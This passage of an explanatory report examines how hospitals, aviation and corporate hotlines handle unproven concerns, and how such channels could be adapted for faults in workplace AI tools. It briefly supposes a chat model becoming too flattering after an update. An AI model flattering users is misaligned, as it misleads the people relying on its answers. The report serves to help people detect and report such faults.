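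In the treatment room, the patient had felt something like an electric shock. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations indicated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

Engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and they suggested an electrical problem instead. The patient had only described what the beam felt like, but his description was now being treated as a theory about the cause. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the centre resumed using the machine on 7 April.

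Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and saw the same message. This time the intercom was working, and she heard him moaning. She went straight to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, who took the machine out of service. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and the two of them repeated her steps until they could reproduce Malfunction 54. The error depended on how fast she edited the prescription. If she was quick enough, the software treated her entry as finished while she was still correcting it, and could then set one part of the machine for X-rays and another for electrons.

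Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce the error that gave two patients fatal overdoses. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce it, Hager told him about the speed, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine. Without that detail, the engineers could have run a thousand slow tests without seeing the error. The operator knew no more about the software than they did, but after years in the job she typed the way a real user types.

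Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, heard about the accidents. His centre taught students on an older model, the Therac-20, which blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when a new class started, then stopped for months. Borger realised that beginners made and corrected mistakes in unusual ways, and by experimenting he traced the blown fuses to the same bug. No one was injured because the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that stopped the beam from turning on. Borger reported the bug to the Food and Drug Administration, which notified the machine's other users.

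## Hospital and aviation channels that accept a concern without proof

The operator in Tyler got a quick response because Fritz Hager worked at the same hospital and was willing to stop the machine. She only had to tell him what had happened, without explaining the fault. Few workers can count on finding someone like that, so some hospitals and the American aviation authorities have set up channels where people can report a concern and someone else investigates whether it is justified.

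### A nurse's worry as grounds for a call

A rapid response team is a group of hospital staff, usually with intensive-care training, who come to a ward when a patient is getting worse. Doctors at Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up one of the first in 1990. Ward staff could call the team when a measurement such as pulse or breathing rate crossed a fixed limit, or when they were seriously worried, even if every measurement was acceptable. According to *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, hospitals increasingly treat a nurse's worry as a sufficient reason on its own.

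Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed 18 studies in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* to find out what lay behind nurses' worry. They found 37 signs and grouped them under ten headings. Most were things a nurse could describe, such as a change in breathing, agitation, or a patient who was not recovering as expected. One was a nurse's conviction that something was wrong, even when she could not explain why.

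In 2016 the same Dutch group reported how well nurses' worry predicted deterioration in 3,522 surgical patients, 102 of whom died unexpectedly or needed an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction, worry alone scored 0.81 and a standard measure based on vital signs scored 0.86. Adding worry to the vital signs raised the result only to 0.87, but adding the specific signs behind the worry raised it to 0.91. Worry was informative even when unexplained, but a short list of what the nurse had noticed was more useful to a team that already had the vital signs.

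*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) describes a study at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota in which nurses gave each patient a worry score on a five-point scale at the start of every shift. Outcome events occurred 169 times in 31,159 patient-shifts, or about once in 184. A score above 2 multiplied the odds of a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours by about 18, and a score above 3 by about 40. In the invented example of Dana's office, a report multiplied the odds of danger by only 6. But serious deterioration is so rare that, if a patient's starting chance was about 0.5 percent, these scores would raise it to only about 9 and 18 percent.

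Nurses' worry is probably somewhat less accurate than the two studies suggest. A worried nurse calls a doctor, who may then move the patient to intensive care, so the worry can help cause the event it predicts. At the Mayo Clinic, reviewers agreed with 79 percent of the concerns of nurses who had worked for more than a year and 68 percent of those of newer nurses.

Giving staff the right to call does not guarantee better results. The MERIT trial (2005) randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce rapid response teams or carry on as before. The hospitals with teams had nearly three times as many emergency calls (8.7 per 1,000 admissions against 3.1), but no clear reduction in the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive-care admissions and unexpected deaths. One likely reason is that staff called the team for only about 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria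 for a call and later went to intensive care.

### Finding concern in the records

Nurses often record a worry without telling anyone directly. In paper charts, they could put a coloured sheet at the front or circle a reading in red. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* points out that electronic records have no equally visible signal, and that colleagues rarely look at the comments nurses type into them.

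CONCERN is software designed to detect nurses' unease about a patient from the records they keep. An uneasy nurse tends to check vital signs more often than the schedule requires and to add comments to the readings. The software uses patterns like these to estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate, and shows the estimate to the whole care team. The nurse does not have to contradict a doctor or even decide to make a report.

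*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) described a trial that would randomly assign whole hospital units, rather than individual patients, to use the CONCERN system or not. The results, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered 60,893 hospital stays over a year in 74 units of two American health systems. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death at any given point in a stay was about 36 percent lower in the units with CONCERN. Stays were about a tenth shorter, and the risk of sepsis was about 7 percent lower.

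Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25 percent. Teams may have moved patients sooner, which could partly explain why fewer died, but the extra transfers also meant more work for intensive care. The fall in deaths is large for a change in what appears on a screen, so another trial would be valuable. This trial also could not show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' judgment and how much from the extra attention that any risk score might attract.

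An office could apply the same idea to AI faults by counting how often staff correct, override or rerun a tool. Dana's three corrections would have appeared in the count even if she had told nobody, and so would the Allegheny workers' decisions to disregard scores that were too low. But managers might use the count to judge staff. People who expect corrections to lower their productivity figures will make fewer of them, and the office will lose both the warning and the corrected file.

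### Martha's Rule

In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills died of sepsis in an English hospital, where she was being treated for a pancreatic injury from a bicycle fall. Staff had not responded to her family's concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

NHS England's *Martha's Rule* describes a system in which staff ask patients at least daily how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. A patient, relative, carer or member of staff who thinks the ward team is not responding to a deterioration can call a dedicated number at the hospital, and a different team will review the patient. The caller doesn't need a diagnosis or an abnormal reading.

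The calls from September 2024 to May 2026 had these results:

| Result | Number | Calls per result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any call | 16,160 | 1 |
| The call concerned acute deterioration | 4,986 | 3.2 |
| The patient's treatment changed as well | 2,965 | 5.5 |
| That change was a transfer or referral to more intensive or specialist care | 664 | 24 |

So it takes about three calls to find one patient who is acutely deteriorating, between five and six to find one whose treatment needs to change, and 24 to find one who needs a transfer or referral of the most serious kind. Another 4,208 calls exposed clinical problems such as a delayed test or a medication issue. Counting those and the treatment changes, 44 percent of calls led staff to deal with a medical problem.

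Staff were right more often than families or patients. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports that, up to that month, 60 percent of the 1,937 staff calls concerned acute deterioration, compared with 29 percent of calls from families and carers and 20 percent from patients. Clinical training must explain some of the gap. But staff may also wait until they are nearly certain before going over a colleague's head, which would raise their percentage by leaving out weaker concerns. Staff made only 14 percent of all calls. Martha's parents, quoted in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), see the staff calls as clear evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to challenge affect hospital care every day.

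The calls also identified patients whom the usual measurements had not flagged. Hospitals calculate an early warning score from readings such as heart rate and temperature, and a high score triggers a review. Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls, and in 1,816 of these the last score was too low to trigger a review. The review after the call still changed the patient's care in 69 percent of those 1,816 cases, compared with 82 percent when the score was high enough. People have less reason to call when a high score has already brought help, so these figures do not mean that the score misses four out of five deteriorating patients. But a reviewer who dismissed every call about a patient without an abnormal score would have missed more than 1,200 patients who needed a change in care.

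NHS England believes the scheme is saving lives. That is plausible, but the counts do not prove it because there is no comparison group. Some of these patients would have got the same treatment a few hours later without a call. In 42 percent of the deterioration calls up to March 2026, the reviewers gave advice but made no changes.

The work involved has been modest so far. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports a record 1,678 calls in July 2026 and more than 19,000 since the scheme began. Across about 220 hospital sites, the July figure averages one call per site every four days, though some hospitals had introduced the scheme only on certain wards. Seven hospital trusts tested it in their emergency departments between September 2025 and March 2026, received 69 calls, and needed no extra clinical staff. If a review takes an hour, which is a guess,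 reviewers spend five or six hours for each change in treatment.

Automatic alerts can be much more tiring than concerns phoned in by people. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* describes sepsis software that sends alerts for many patients who are clearly not at risk, until nurses tire of them. A person has to find a number and make a call, and that small effort probably discourages many trivial reports.

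Some people who need Martha's Rule may also be discouraged from using it. Researchers who studied three early hospitals found barriers for patients who were isolated, had cognitive impairments, or struggled with the language. In their survey of 2,047 people, 32 percent had heard of Martha's Rule, and those with a higher education were four times as likely to know of it. The researchers also wanted hospitals to tell patients more clearly what staff had done after a call. An employer that announces an AI reporting line in one email to permanent staff would probably miss the contractors who see much of the output.

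### Stopping the line

Toyota gave its assembly workers a cord, called an andon, to pull when they saw a defect. Virginia Mason Institute's *How Can Andons Improve Patient Safety?* explains that the manager stopped the line completely only if the workers could not fix the problem within a set time. Others then rushed to help, and afterwards looked for a way to keep the defect from recurring. Because the first response was quick and caused little disruption, a worker could pull the cord on a suspicion.

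Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, adapted the idea into what it calls patient safety alerts. Cathie Furman, who was in charge of quality, recalls in Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade* that executives feared "we would never get the line started again." The chief executive, Gary Kaplan, insisted on going ahead and asked each member of the executive committee to promise to drop everything when an alert came in. He wanted an executive to respond, rather than the caller's supervisor, to show that the hospital was serious.

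*Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) describes a hospital where any employee who saw a situation that could harm a patient had to halt the activity and report it at once. The hospital then investigated. Such a duty can make the conversation easier, because a cleaner who stops a senior surgeon is following an instruction that applies to everyone, and the surgeon has less reason to take it as a personal attack.

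Staff at every level of the Virginia Mason hospital could send a safety alert by phone or online. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports that they sent the 50,000th in September 2014. By the end of that year they were sending an average of 879 alerts, apparently per month, or about 29 a day. The hospital set a goal of 1,000 a month.

Aiming for more alerts makes sense if the hospital believes that most hazards still go unreported. However, a rising count doesn't show that patients were safer, and these figures come from the hospital's own institute, which teaches its methods to others. Executives could hardly stop their other work for each of 29 alerts a day, so a system that grows this much needs triage.

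### NASA's reporting system for aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia because its crew had misunderstood when they could descend. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a reporting programme. Pilots had reason to distrust the programme because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no such power, therefore began receiving the reports instead.

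The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts a report from any interested person, however minor the incident seemed. Most reports come from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others in the industry, according to the NASA ASRS newsletter *CALLBACK*. Aviation experts read the reports and may phone the reporter for details. NASA ASRS's *UAS Safety*, its guidance for drone operators, explains that staff then remove names and make dates and times less precise. They return the identifying part of the form to the reporter, who can use it as proof of filing.

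Proof of filing matters because the FAA will not fine people or suspend their licences for violations they committed unintentionally and reported to NASA, though it may still record the violations. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the limits. The reporter must file within 10 days of the event or of learning about it, and must not have been found in violation of another rule in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

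ASRS receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from ACSF, a safety foundation for charter airlines, gives an average of 11,000 a month for the first part of 2025. Only about one report in 400 leads to a specific warning. In 2023 officials expected more than 100,000 reports and about 243 alert notices to organisations that could fix a hazard, according to General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023). The other reports still go into the records that researchers and trainers use, and one that seemed unimportant may help to explain a later one.

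NASA does not verify the reports submitted to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). *ASRS Database Online* describes NASA's task as passing information to authorities who can investigate and decide whether to act. ASRS can therefore accept a report that its author cannot prove, but nobody should treat a report in the database as an established fact.

The number of reports also cannot show how often something goes wrong. Suppose pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times in one year and report 10 percent of those cases, then stray 800 times the next year and report 20 percent. Reports rise from 100 to 160 even though pilots strayed less often. In 2023 officials celebrated a 52 percent increase in reports since 2020, but airlines had flown far less during the pandemic. The promise of protection also encourages people to report broken rules more than other hazards. *Aviation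 Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online guide, cautions against statistical claims based only on the number of reports.

The charter foundation met this problem in its own, smaller programme, where monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation thought better weather, safer flying and improved training might explain the fall, but acknowledged that people might also have been reporting less. An employer whose AI complaints dropped by a third would likewise be unsure whether there were fewer problems or people were reporting fewer of them.

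### What a channel for AI faults would need

The hospital and aviation systems differ in speed and scale, but they all let people report before they can explain, and they give the explaining to somebody else. An employer could adapt their main features for a workplace AI tool:

| Feature | Existing example | Version for an AI tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low threshold | A relative's worry is enough for a Martha's Rule review | "This looks wrong for this person" is enough, with the cause left blank |
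| Independent reviewer | A clinical team other than the patient's own | Someone who did not choose the tool and can put a decision on hold |
| Feedback | ASRS returns proof of filing and publishes lessons in a newsletter | A reply by a set date, with an account of what the reviewer checked |
| No penalty for a mistake | Virginia Mason requires staff to report a possible danger | Mistaken reports stay out of appraisals and productivity figures |

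Feedback can conflict with anonymity. Once ASRS staff have removed a reporter's name, they can no longer tell that person what happened next, which is one reason for staff to phone the reporter with questions first. An AI reporting line could give each reporter a random case number to look up the reply without revealing who they are.

Finding an independent reviewer may be the hardest part. A hospital already has other clinicians on duty, but a small benefits office may have nobody who both knows the work and had no part in buying the tool. It could arrange for a senior caseworker in another office to take the calls.

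A greater difficulty is that a rapid response team can examine the patient straight away, while a reviewer may be unable to reproduce a rare AI fault, just as AECL's engineers could not in Tyler. It helps to handle the affected person's case separately from the fault. When Dana reports that the tool left out a disability, a colleague can check the form and stop the refusal letter, even if the tool never repeats the omission. This is similar to what happens under Martha's Rule. Finding out whether the tool is unreliable may take weeks and reports from many offices. A system like ASRS suits that task better because it can keep an unproven report until similar ones arrive.

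Matching the reports would be harder than in aviation, where pilots who misread the same approach can all name the airport, because two caseworkers may be using the same model under different product names. The vendor would need to attach the model's version and settings to each report automatically.

ASRS's protection would also be only partly useful here. It encourages pilots to admit their own mistakes, so something similar could help a helpline worker who had read out a wrong dose from an AI draft. But Dana has broken no rule. She risks a bad appraisal or the end of her contract, and a regulator's promise not to fine her would not protect her from either.

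A rapid review would be little help to a chat reviewer who thinks a model has become too flattering, because there may be no single conversation that anyone needs to stop. Collecting reports could still help. If 30 reviewers independently described the same change within a week of an update, the company would have good reason to compare the old and new versions on the same questions, even if no reviewer could say what caused the change.

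## What the records of corporate ethics hotlines show

Many large employers have an ethics hotline, which is a phone number, web form or email address for reporting misconduct. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires publicly traded companies to let employees report accounting concerns anonymously. But Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that only 0.7 percent of reports to American public companies concerned accounting, while 54.9 percent concerned human resources matters such as harassment. The hotline may be the only formal channel for someone with a concern about an AI tool.

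### From the first call to the reply

Most companies pay an outside firm to run the hotline. More than 90 percent of those studied by Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, did so. A report then goes through roughly these steps:

| Step | What usually happens | How an AI concern can go astray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | An operator takes notes, or the reporter fills in a form | The form asks when it happened and who knew, but not what the tool produced |
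| Case number | The reporter gets a number for checking replies | An anonymous reporter who never checks can't answer questions |
| Triage | Someone sorts the report by type | No type fits |
| Assignment | The case goes to human resources, lawyers, auditors or safety staff | None of them can open the tool's logs |
| Investigation | The investigator interviews people and reads documents | The investigator examines the person who used the tool |
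| Finding | The investigator decides whether the report was correct | A fault that nobody can reproduce goes down as a mistake |
| Feedback | The reporter gets a short reply, but seldom learns the outcome | Staff don't know whether to trust the tool |

Suppose Dana calls the hotline because the IT department never answered. She says that a tool is leaving disabilities out of its summaries, and the operator records this as disability discrimination, which sends it to human resources. NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines and case-management software, publishes the definitions it uses to sort reports, and it generally defines discrimination as an employer treating an employee worse in pay, position or other terms of work. A human resources officer applying that definition would find that no employee had been treated worse, and could close the case without looking at any application forms. Dana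 can make this less likely by saying first that the problem is in the software and that it affects applicants.

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* sorts reports into 24 types, none of them for AI. The closest are product quality, data privacy, "Other Business Integrity" and "Other", which has also included complaints about breakroom snacks.

Referring a case to another department can also make it look resolved when it isn't. In 2025, organisations closed between 15 and 25 percent of cases within 24 hours, depending on the category. NAVEX warns that too many of these are still under investigation in another department. If human resources passed Dana's report to IT and marked it closed, the record would show a finished case even though her complaint was back with the department that had already ignored it.

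### Do hotlines answer?

In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested hotlines by sending invented concerns to a random sample of 250 companies from 685 large and medium-sized American firms. Over two months, Soltes sent nearly all of them four messages about possible bribery, held-back invoices, harassment and discrimination. Each message asked for advice on a situation, so that a company could answer without starting a costly investigation. Soltes also called the phone lines and followed the web links.

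One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting. Some phone lines were dead, some emails bounced, and some links led to the wrong page. One supposedly anonymous hotline accepted emails only from company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered said it was a wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offered to take an anonymous report. Thirteen percent of the companies' codes of conduct discouraged anonymous reports.

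Only about 10 percent of the companies that received the messages failed to respond in time, which Soltes generally defined as within two weeks. This is good evidence that hotlines are not just for show, at least at big companies. Soltes left out smaller companies, which are less likely to have a dedicated compliance department.

The answers were less reassuring because companies disagreed. In the bribery message, a city council member who might later vote on the company's zoning wanted to use its parking lot for his child's school. The 46 companies that gave a definite answer without asking for more facts split almost evenly between yes and no. On the invoices, some companies warned of possible fraud while others saw ordinary cash management. If compliance offices disagree this much about familiar problems, someone reporting a concern about an AI tool shouldn't treat one office's quick verdict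 as final.

Soltes could observe only the first reply, and a company can answer a hotline report promptly and still investigate it badly. He quotes an audit manager at ADT, a security-systems company, who admitted that before 2014 nobody adequately investigated the more than 100 fraud allegations the hotline received each year. An investigation eventually found more than seven calls over two years that could have exposed one theft scheme early. The scheme cost over $100,000, and acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

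### What the benchmark figures measure

For 2025, NAVEX analysed 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. It left out organisations that received fewer than ten reports, so the figures exclude the least-used hotlines. For most measures, NAVEX gives the median across organisations.

| Measure | Median organisation, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65, a record |
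| Share of reports made anonymously | 55% |
| Substantiation rate, all reports | 44% |
| Substantiation rate, named reports | 50% |
| Substantiation rate, anonymous reports | 34% |
| Anonymous reports whose author returned to the system at least once | 31% |
| Time to close a case | 28 days, up from 21 in 2024 |

Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, found a similar anonymous share, 56 percent. But NAVEX's breakdown by type of concern implies that only about 28 percent of its 2.37 million reports were anonymous. The organisations with the most reports probably receive many of them in person, and nearly everyone who reports in person gives a name.

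The substantiation rate depends on how investigators classify reports they can't confirm or reject. NAVEX excludes cases closed for insufficient information from its rate. If investigators confirm 35 of 100 reports, reject 45 and can't decide on 20, the published rate is 44 percent. A report of an AI fault that nobody can reproduce belongs with the undecided reports. If an investigator counts it as rejected, a caseworker who reported accurately is recorded as wrong.

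Anonymous reports may do worse for several reasons. Investigators often can't ask follow-up questions, since most anonymous reporters never return. People may also be more willing to sign a report when they are sure of it. Or investigators may trust unsigned reports less, as the auditors in Guthrie's experiment did. We can't tell from the records how much each of these explanations matters, but anonymous reporters can address the first by setting a calendar reminder to check for questions.

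Organisations substantiated 39 percent of reports made by web form and 33 percent of those made by phone, but 60 percent of those made in other ways, mostly face to face. This doesn't prove that talking to a manager works better, because a manager who thinks a complaint is silly may never record it. The complaints that managers do record are probably those that somebody already believed.

NAVEX generally regards a high substantiation rate as a good sign, because it suggests that staff know what to report and that investigators do their job. A high rate can also mean that staff hold back weaker concerns. Most Martha's Rule calls do not involve an acute deterioration. An employer that wants similarly early warnings about an AI tool should expect its substantiation rate to fall below 44 percent.

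Hotlines are also far too slow for some AI faults. A typical organisation takes 28 days to close a case, and at the error rate in Ruth's test, her helpline's assistant would draft more than 50 dangerous answers in that time. She would need to warn her manager the same day and use the hotline only as a second step.

Reports of retaliation had a substantiation rate of 16 percent. Some of those complaints are surely mistaken, but it is also hard to prove that a poor appraisal or the end of a contract was retaliation. Dana should keep her earlier appraisals and a dated copy of her report.

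### Fraud and tips

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 fraud cases in 143 countries and territories. According to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026), 43 percent were detected through tips. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* notes that tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds.

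The data cover only frauds that somebody found and a fraud examiner investigated, so tips may uncover a much smaller share of all fraud. Even so, people who happened to see something uncovered more of these cases than the staff whose job was to look for fraud. Customers supplied another 21 percent of tips and vendors 11 percent. Benefits applicants, patients and callers may likewise see AI errors that staff never notice, and an employer that accepts reports only from employees would miss them.

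### More reports, fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch tested whether a rise in reports is a sign that an organisation is getting worse, as a manager may assume. They used records supplied by NAVEX, covering nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The records showed the type of concern, how much information each report contained, how often managers opened it and what they decided, but not what the reporter had written.

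Companies that received more hotline reports went on to have fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers summarize an earlier draft on just over 900 companies. An increase in hotline use of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies vary, was associated with 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9 percent less in settlements the following year. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 percent. The draft found no sign that busier internal hotlines led to more reports to regulators.

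The researchers' explanation is that reports let managers fix problems before anyone sues. The direction of the result supports this. Serious problems should cause both more reports and more lawsuits, but more reports went with fewer lawsuits, so something must have outweighed that effect.

The reports themselves may not have reduced lawsuits. In the draft, companies that used their hotlines heavily also tended to be older and more profitable, and showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Among a subset of larger companies, those with weak governance used their hotlines less. A well-run company may welcome complaints and also treat people in ways that give them less reason to sue. The researchers adjusted for characteristics they could measure, but outsiders cannot easily measure whether managers listen. The study is therefore strong evidence that a busy hotline is not a bad sign, and weaker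 evidence that a company could avoid lawsuits by encouraging more reports.

### Reports about what someone else saw

Non-expert staff often pass on what a colleague told them. A team leader on Ruth's helpline might report wrong doses that three call handlers had mentioned, without having seen any of the errors first-hand. The people who receive the report may regard it as hearsay. The inspector general of the American intelligence agencies once said on a form that an urgent concern needed first-hand information to count as credible.

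CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019) describes Stubben and Welch's analysis of more than two million reports from 2004 to 2017. Managers were 47.7 percent more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. A report counted as second-hand if the reporter had heard about the matter from someone else or had come across evidence by accident without witnessing the act. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) gives a higher figure, "nearly twice as likely," but the lower one is safer to rely on.

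According to Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019), part of the reason is that first-hand reports are more often about harassment or discrimination, and second-hand ones about accounting and business integrity. NAVEX's 2025 substantiation rates were 39 percent for workplace conduct and 50 percent for accounting. Even if every first-hand report had been about workplace conduct and every second-hand report about accounting, those rates would make second-hand reports only 28 percent more likely to be substantiated. The subject probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though these rates come from later years and vary a lot within each category.

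Motive may explain more of it. People complain about petty wrongs done to themselves but seldom report petty wrongs done to someone else. People with direct knowledge of serious misconduct may also keep quiet because they took part in it.

However, a report counts as substantiated when management accepts it, which doesn't guarantee that it was true. Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024), in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, also ran experiments, which suggested that managers suspect first-hand reporters of acting in their own interest but assume that second-hand reporters pass on only legitimate concerns. Some of the 47.7 percent difference may therefore reflect managers' greater trust in second-hand reports. But these reports probably contain real information, since companies that received more of them later faced fewer lawsuits and fines.

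This may matter for AI tools that affect the person complaining. When a nurse objects to the software that sets her own shifts, a manager can easily attribute the complaint to self-interest. The manager may take the same complaint more seriously from a colleague whose shifts are fine. Dana faces less of this problem because the missing disabilities harm applicants, not her.

First-hand reports contained more detail than second-hand ones, so the team leader should attach the call handlers' own notes or ask the handlers to speak to the investigator. She should also say whether the three handlers saw separate errors or were all describing the same call.

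### Looking for a culprit

Hotlines are designed for cases where somebody broke a rule. NAVEX sorts the results of substantiated reports into discipline, dismissal or other departure, training, policy change, referral, no action and "other", with no separate category for repairing a faulty product. In 2025 about a third of these reports ended in discipline and about 7 percent in a policy change.

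Ethics hotlines are well suited to a report that an employee pasted confidential files into a public chatbot, because it involves a person, a rule and a likely penalty. When an AI tool is faulty, there may be no broken rule and nobody to blame. An investigator used to looking for a culprit may then blame whoever was closest to the problem. If Ruth reported that the assistant's drafts contained wrong doses, the investigator might spend the first week checking whether she had read any of them out to callers.

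Companies also have less reason to keep the outcome secret when a report is about an AI system. Soltes found that companies rarely tell people who file reports what came of them, because they worry about lawsuits and the privacy of the accused. Software has no privacy to protect, so the company can tell everyone who uses the tool what it found, and they may need to know to do their jobs safely.

### Should AI have its own line?

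A separate intake for AI concerns would solve several of these problems. Its form could ask for the details a flaw report needs, and the person receiving the reports could open the logs and match reports about the same tool. Staff might also find it easier to use a line for reporting a tool than one for accusing a colleague.

One argument against a separate line for AI concerns is that reporters often can't tell whether a bad result comes from a fault, a misuse or a manager's decision. With two lines, they have to make that judgement before anyone has investigated. Each extra line is also one more that can stop working. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) warns that reporting systems use up substantial resources and can make a company look compliant when misconduct is common. A new AI inbox that nobody has time to read would have both effects.

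At the median rate, an employer with 500 people gets about eight reports a year across all subjects. A hotline only for AI concerns might go months without a report, so whoever was responsible for it would get little practice. NAVEX recommends collecting reports from every source in one database. It sells such databases, but the ADT case supports the advice, because investigators there didn't talk to other departments.

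For most employers, the better arrangement is a single hotline that sends software and AI concerns down a separate route. The form would include a question about whether the concern involves software or AI. Answering yes would bring up the extra questions and send a copy of the report to someone who can examine the tool, and compliance staff would keep the case open until that person replied. A large company with many AI tools could reasonably add a dedicated form if its reports went into the same database. Hotline records can't show how much better either arrangement would work, because AI concerns aren't yet counted separately.

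A hotline for concerns about AI systems has to be open to people outside the company's network. Soltes could not test the hotlines of 19 companies, in some cases because the company kept the contact details behind a login, such as on an internal website. A contract data rater without a company account, or a benefits applicant whose claim was wrongly refused, could not have found those details either.

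## Ignored warnings in aviation, public services and driverless cars

Hotline records cover millions of reports but seldom include what one person said or why nobody acted on it. Public inquiries, court cases and press investigations can reconstruct, almost day by day, how a single warning failed. They can't show how often warnings fail, because dangers that managers deal with in time don't lead to inquiries.

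*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) collects cases of this kind to help governments design an office for AI whistleblowers. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57 percent) suffered retaliation. The sources were unclear for three more, so the share could be as high as 67 percent.

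More than 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and roughly 80 percent of those were mid-level employees or executives. This doesn't show that junior staff rarely blow the whistle, because the sample, as Beri and Baker point out, contains only people whose reports succeeded and favours famous cases. A caseworker who told her supervisor, was brushed off and gave up would not be included. Junior staff may report less often, succeed less often, or get less press coverage when they succeed. The retaliation figure has a similar problem, since a dismissal or a death threat helps to make a case famous.

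The four cases below all ended badly and became well known, so they are not representative either. They are useful because the warnings failed at different points.

### Snow on the wings at Dryden

On 10 March 1989, Air Ontario flight 1363 stopped to refuel at Dryden, a small airport in Ontario. The unit that normally started the jet's engines was out of order, and Dryden had no ground equipment to replace it, so the pilots kept one engine running. The airline did not allow de-icing with an engine running, so the captain would have had to shut it down to clear the wings and risk stranding everyone. Snow settled on the wings while the plane waited. It took off without de-icing, failed to climb and crashed into the trees beyond the runway. The crash killed 24 of the 69 people aboard.

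People in the cabin had seen the snow. Sonia Hartwick, the surviving flight attendant, told a public inquiry led by the judge Virgil Moshansky that she had not mentioned it to the pilots because she did not think they welcomed such information from cabin crew. Two airline pilots travelling as passengers had also noticed it, but they assumed the crew knew and did not interfere, out of professional courtesy.

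Hartwick needed no technical proof, because the captain could have checked the wings by looking at them. Technical knowledge alone would not have been enough to make her speak, since the two off-duty pilots on board knew exactly what snow does to a wing and did not speak up.

Rebecca Chute and Earl Wiener studied this hesitation in *Cockpit-Cabin Communication: II. Shall We Tell the Pilots?* (1996). One obstacle they examined was the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars non-essential conversation with the pilots during taxiing, take-off, landing and most flight below 10,000 feet. The rule exists because idle talk has distracted pilots and caused crashes. But flight attendants were unsure what counted as essential, and could expect a reprimand if they guessed wrong. In an earlier article, Chute and Wiener had described pilots and cabin crew as two separate cultures, divided by different managers,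 different training and the cockpit door.

A British crash two months before Dryden shows the same gap. The pilots of a British Midland flight shut down their right engine after a failure in the left one. The captain told the passengers about trouble on the right, while people at the back could see flames on the left. Nobody told him, and 47 people died when the plane crashed near Kegworth.

Under the sterile cockpit rule, the people with the least technical training must decide whether something is technically important. An airline can make this easier with a short list of things that always justify calling the cockpit, such as snow on a wing, smoke or a strange noise. An office that tells staff to report only "serious" AI faults creates the same difficulty. Ruth's helpline could instead tell call handlers to report any draft that contradicts the dosing sheet, so they wouldn't have to judge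 how serious the fault is.

### The Post Office and its computer

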